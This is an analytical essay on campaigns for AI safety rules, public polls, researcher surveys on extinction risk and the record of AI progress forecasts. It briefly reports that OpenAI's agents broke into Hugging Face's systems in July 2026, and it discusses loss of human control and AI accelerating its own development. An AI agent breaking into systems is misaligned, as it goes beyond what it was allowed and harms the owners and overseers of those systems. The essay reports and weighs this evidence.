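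| California, 2024 | Duties to prevent catastrophic harm | A state senator, backed by professors and AI company staff | Developers cannot foresee every misuse | State Senate approval after 3 months, then a veto | Three narrower state laws | One in force; two start in January 2027 |
| Federal testing, 2026 | Stronger safeguards against AI hacking | Anthropic, which built the model | Tests could cost the US its lead | Order on voluntary tests within 2 months | None on testing; a temporary export order | Test procedures still secret in September |
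| Staff statement on pacing, 2026 | Tools to slow automated AI development | People who build frontier AI | China would not slow down | Trump rejected a slowdown after 7 weeks | None | Three proposals in Congress |
| Right to warn and resignations, 2024–26 | Freedom to criticise; later, a call to leave | Current and former employees, then Bengio | Insiders do more good by staying | California's whistleblower law after 16 months | Protection for reports to officials and managers | In force; does not cover public disclosures |

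Four of the disputes led to binding rules that still apply. Cities, American states and the European Union made these rules. The US federal government and the United Nations made none that lasted. California's safety duties and whistleblower protections come from the same law, so they are not really separate successes.

A quick response did not mean a law would follow. The Senate held a hearing seven weeks after the pause letter, but Congress passed no law in response. Whistleblowers got legal protection after waiting 16 months.

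### Why some requests succeeded

Requests were most successful when one authority governed everyone who had to comply. Boston's council controls Boston's police, and the EU and California can set conditions for any company that does business there. A ban on autonomous weapons needs the consent of rival armies, and a lasting slowdown of frontier AI probably needs the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. One expert thinks such a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

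But the authority must also want to act. A single government ran the missile defence programme, and critics could not persuade it to give up a technology it wanted. Congress could have ordered American companies to pause in 2023 but did not try.

Governments seem to act faster when harm has been measured, as with the city bans on facial recognition and the reaction to Mythos. But the EU and California regulated catastrophic risks that nobody had measured, and the federal government responded to a measured danger with voluntary tests rather than binding rules.

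Recent incidents have prompted more action from companies than from legislatures. Amazon suspended police use of its software after George Floyd's murder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Treasury responded to calls for a wider pause by saying that "the Chinese won't pause". No comparable incident preceded the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's 2025 law.

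California offers the best test of whether modest requests do better, because the same governor vetoed a strong bill and signed a weaker one a year later. But the bill's strength was not the only thing that changed, since an expert group reported in the meantime and the evidence of risk grew. Modest requests also make it easier to collect signatures. *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools, now has 1,386 signers, but it has not produced a rule, while the EU adopted far heavier duties.

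Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly because the favourable conditions often occurred together. For example, San Francisco banned facial recognition after measured errors and a false arrest, and the city also controlled its own police, so nobody can say which condition mattered most.

### Did the warnings change opinion and policy?

The evidence that the 2023 statements changed policy is mostly chronological, except in the case of that year's British summit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces events from the pause letter to the Bletchley Declaration, but cautions that greater concern does not necessarily change policy. It also calculates that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest if the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with what the country would gain by racing. Researchers' warnings could therefore influence governments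 by raising their estimate of that harm, even if officials care only about their own country.

The order of events alone cannot show that this happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the pause letter and ChatGPT four months before it. Suppose that newspapers printed 100 stories about AI risk in February 2023, 200 in March and 400 in April. The letter would not necessarily explain the doubling in April, because coverage had also doubled the month before. To isolate the letter's effect, a researcher would need to know how much coverage April would have had without it. Counts of speeches in Congress have the same problem, because legislators read the same news and use the same products as everyone else.

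Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees a warning. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about extinction.

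This experiment is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about politicians, who have time for only a few hearings and laws. Domínguez Hernández and other critics argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented social and environmental harms, which an experiment on individual readers cannot test. Reading a few headlines once also cannot reproduce months of news coverage.

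Polls show that Americans were worried about AI well before the resignations and executives' warnings of autumn 2026. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. It also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though few people would object to one if a pollster does not mention its drawbacks.

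After the September warnings, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This figure is not comparable with the 53% from a year earlier because the questions differed. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that a moderate risk but would not call extinction likely. Only asking similar samples the same question before and after the warnings could show a change.

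In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

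Fear of losing a job could explain much of this even without researchers' statements. A truck driver interviewed for the October poll imagined driverless trucks running day and night. Data centres had also become an issue in major political races before the midterm elections, and a voter who objects to one nearby may support limits on AI without having heard of an open letter. Products, hacking incidents and the warnings reached the public in the same months, so the polls cannot separate their effects.

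Public opinion has not decided federal policy either. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he continued to oppose a slowdown. Respondents trusted the two parties about equally on AI, which gives politicians less reason to compete over it.

### What AI researchers think about risk and pace

People who say that experts fear extinction and people who say that hardly any do can both cite large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

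*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on one version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from summer 2024 in which researchers wrote down the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll.

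O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. The criticism is fair, since someone may write "5%" only because the form requires a number. But their question measures priorities, not how many researchers take extinction seriously. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about fraud this year. Another 4% named alignment and control, concerns that overlap with the fear of catastrophe. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and neither supports the claim that most researchers expect disaster.

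Low response rates also limit what the surveys can show. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and used 4,260 answers, or about 4%. If people with strong opinions were more likely to reply, the results overstate how common those opinions are. The *Views* paper describes an extreme example, a Harvard event on AI risk where the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before hearing anything.

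*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on replies from about a tenth of 1,090 experts, found the least concern among those who knew least about AI safety. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. A single survey is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, almost a year before company staff issued a public statement about it. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased models, but their employers also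 benefit commercially from belief in rapid progress.

Fewer surveys have asked about pace. Four in ten respondents in a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Concern has probably grown, but the surveys asked different questions, and someone who opposes developing AI as quickly as possible may still be content with the current pace.

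### Who forecast the speed of AI correctly

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. A year earlier, respondents had given 2060 as the date for every task.

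In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The forecasters included Todd, AI experts, and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
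| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
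| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own mistake was partly about how test scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

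*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was closer than most forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organise the right-to-warn letter, co-wrote it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, and later raised this to about 75%.

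AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, because four of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August were wrong. These included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site selects the boldest public claims and counts a late success as a miss. Amodei's prediction was too early and too broad, but far from absurd, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's own code by May 2026. Hinton's prediction was about jobs as well as technology.

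The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

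Models have improved less on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean a model can replace any employee for 27 hours.

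In November an outside assessment gave some support to the July signers' warning that AI might soon speed up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so a year's progress at the old rate might now take four to nine months. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

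### Being right about speed and being right about harm

The forecasting record counts against people who opposed action because they thought powerful AI was decades away. It is much weaker evidence that powerful AI will be catastrophic. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2035. If it arrives, one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%, so their estimates of the overall risk are 2% and 0.02%. If the past two years of progress lead both to raise the chance of superhuman AI to 80%, their risk estimates quadruple to 8% and 0.08%. The first is still 100 times the second, because test scores and time horizons provide little evidence about what such a system would do.

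Faster progress can also make harm more likely by leaving less time to find and fix faults. The size of this increase depends on how hard the faults are to fix, and researchers still disagree about that. The break-ins of summer 2026 are more direct evidence of danger than any forecast, though they were far less serious than a permanent loss of human control.

The record on present harms is also separate, because Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru could measure the errors of software already on sale without predicting how fast AI would advance.
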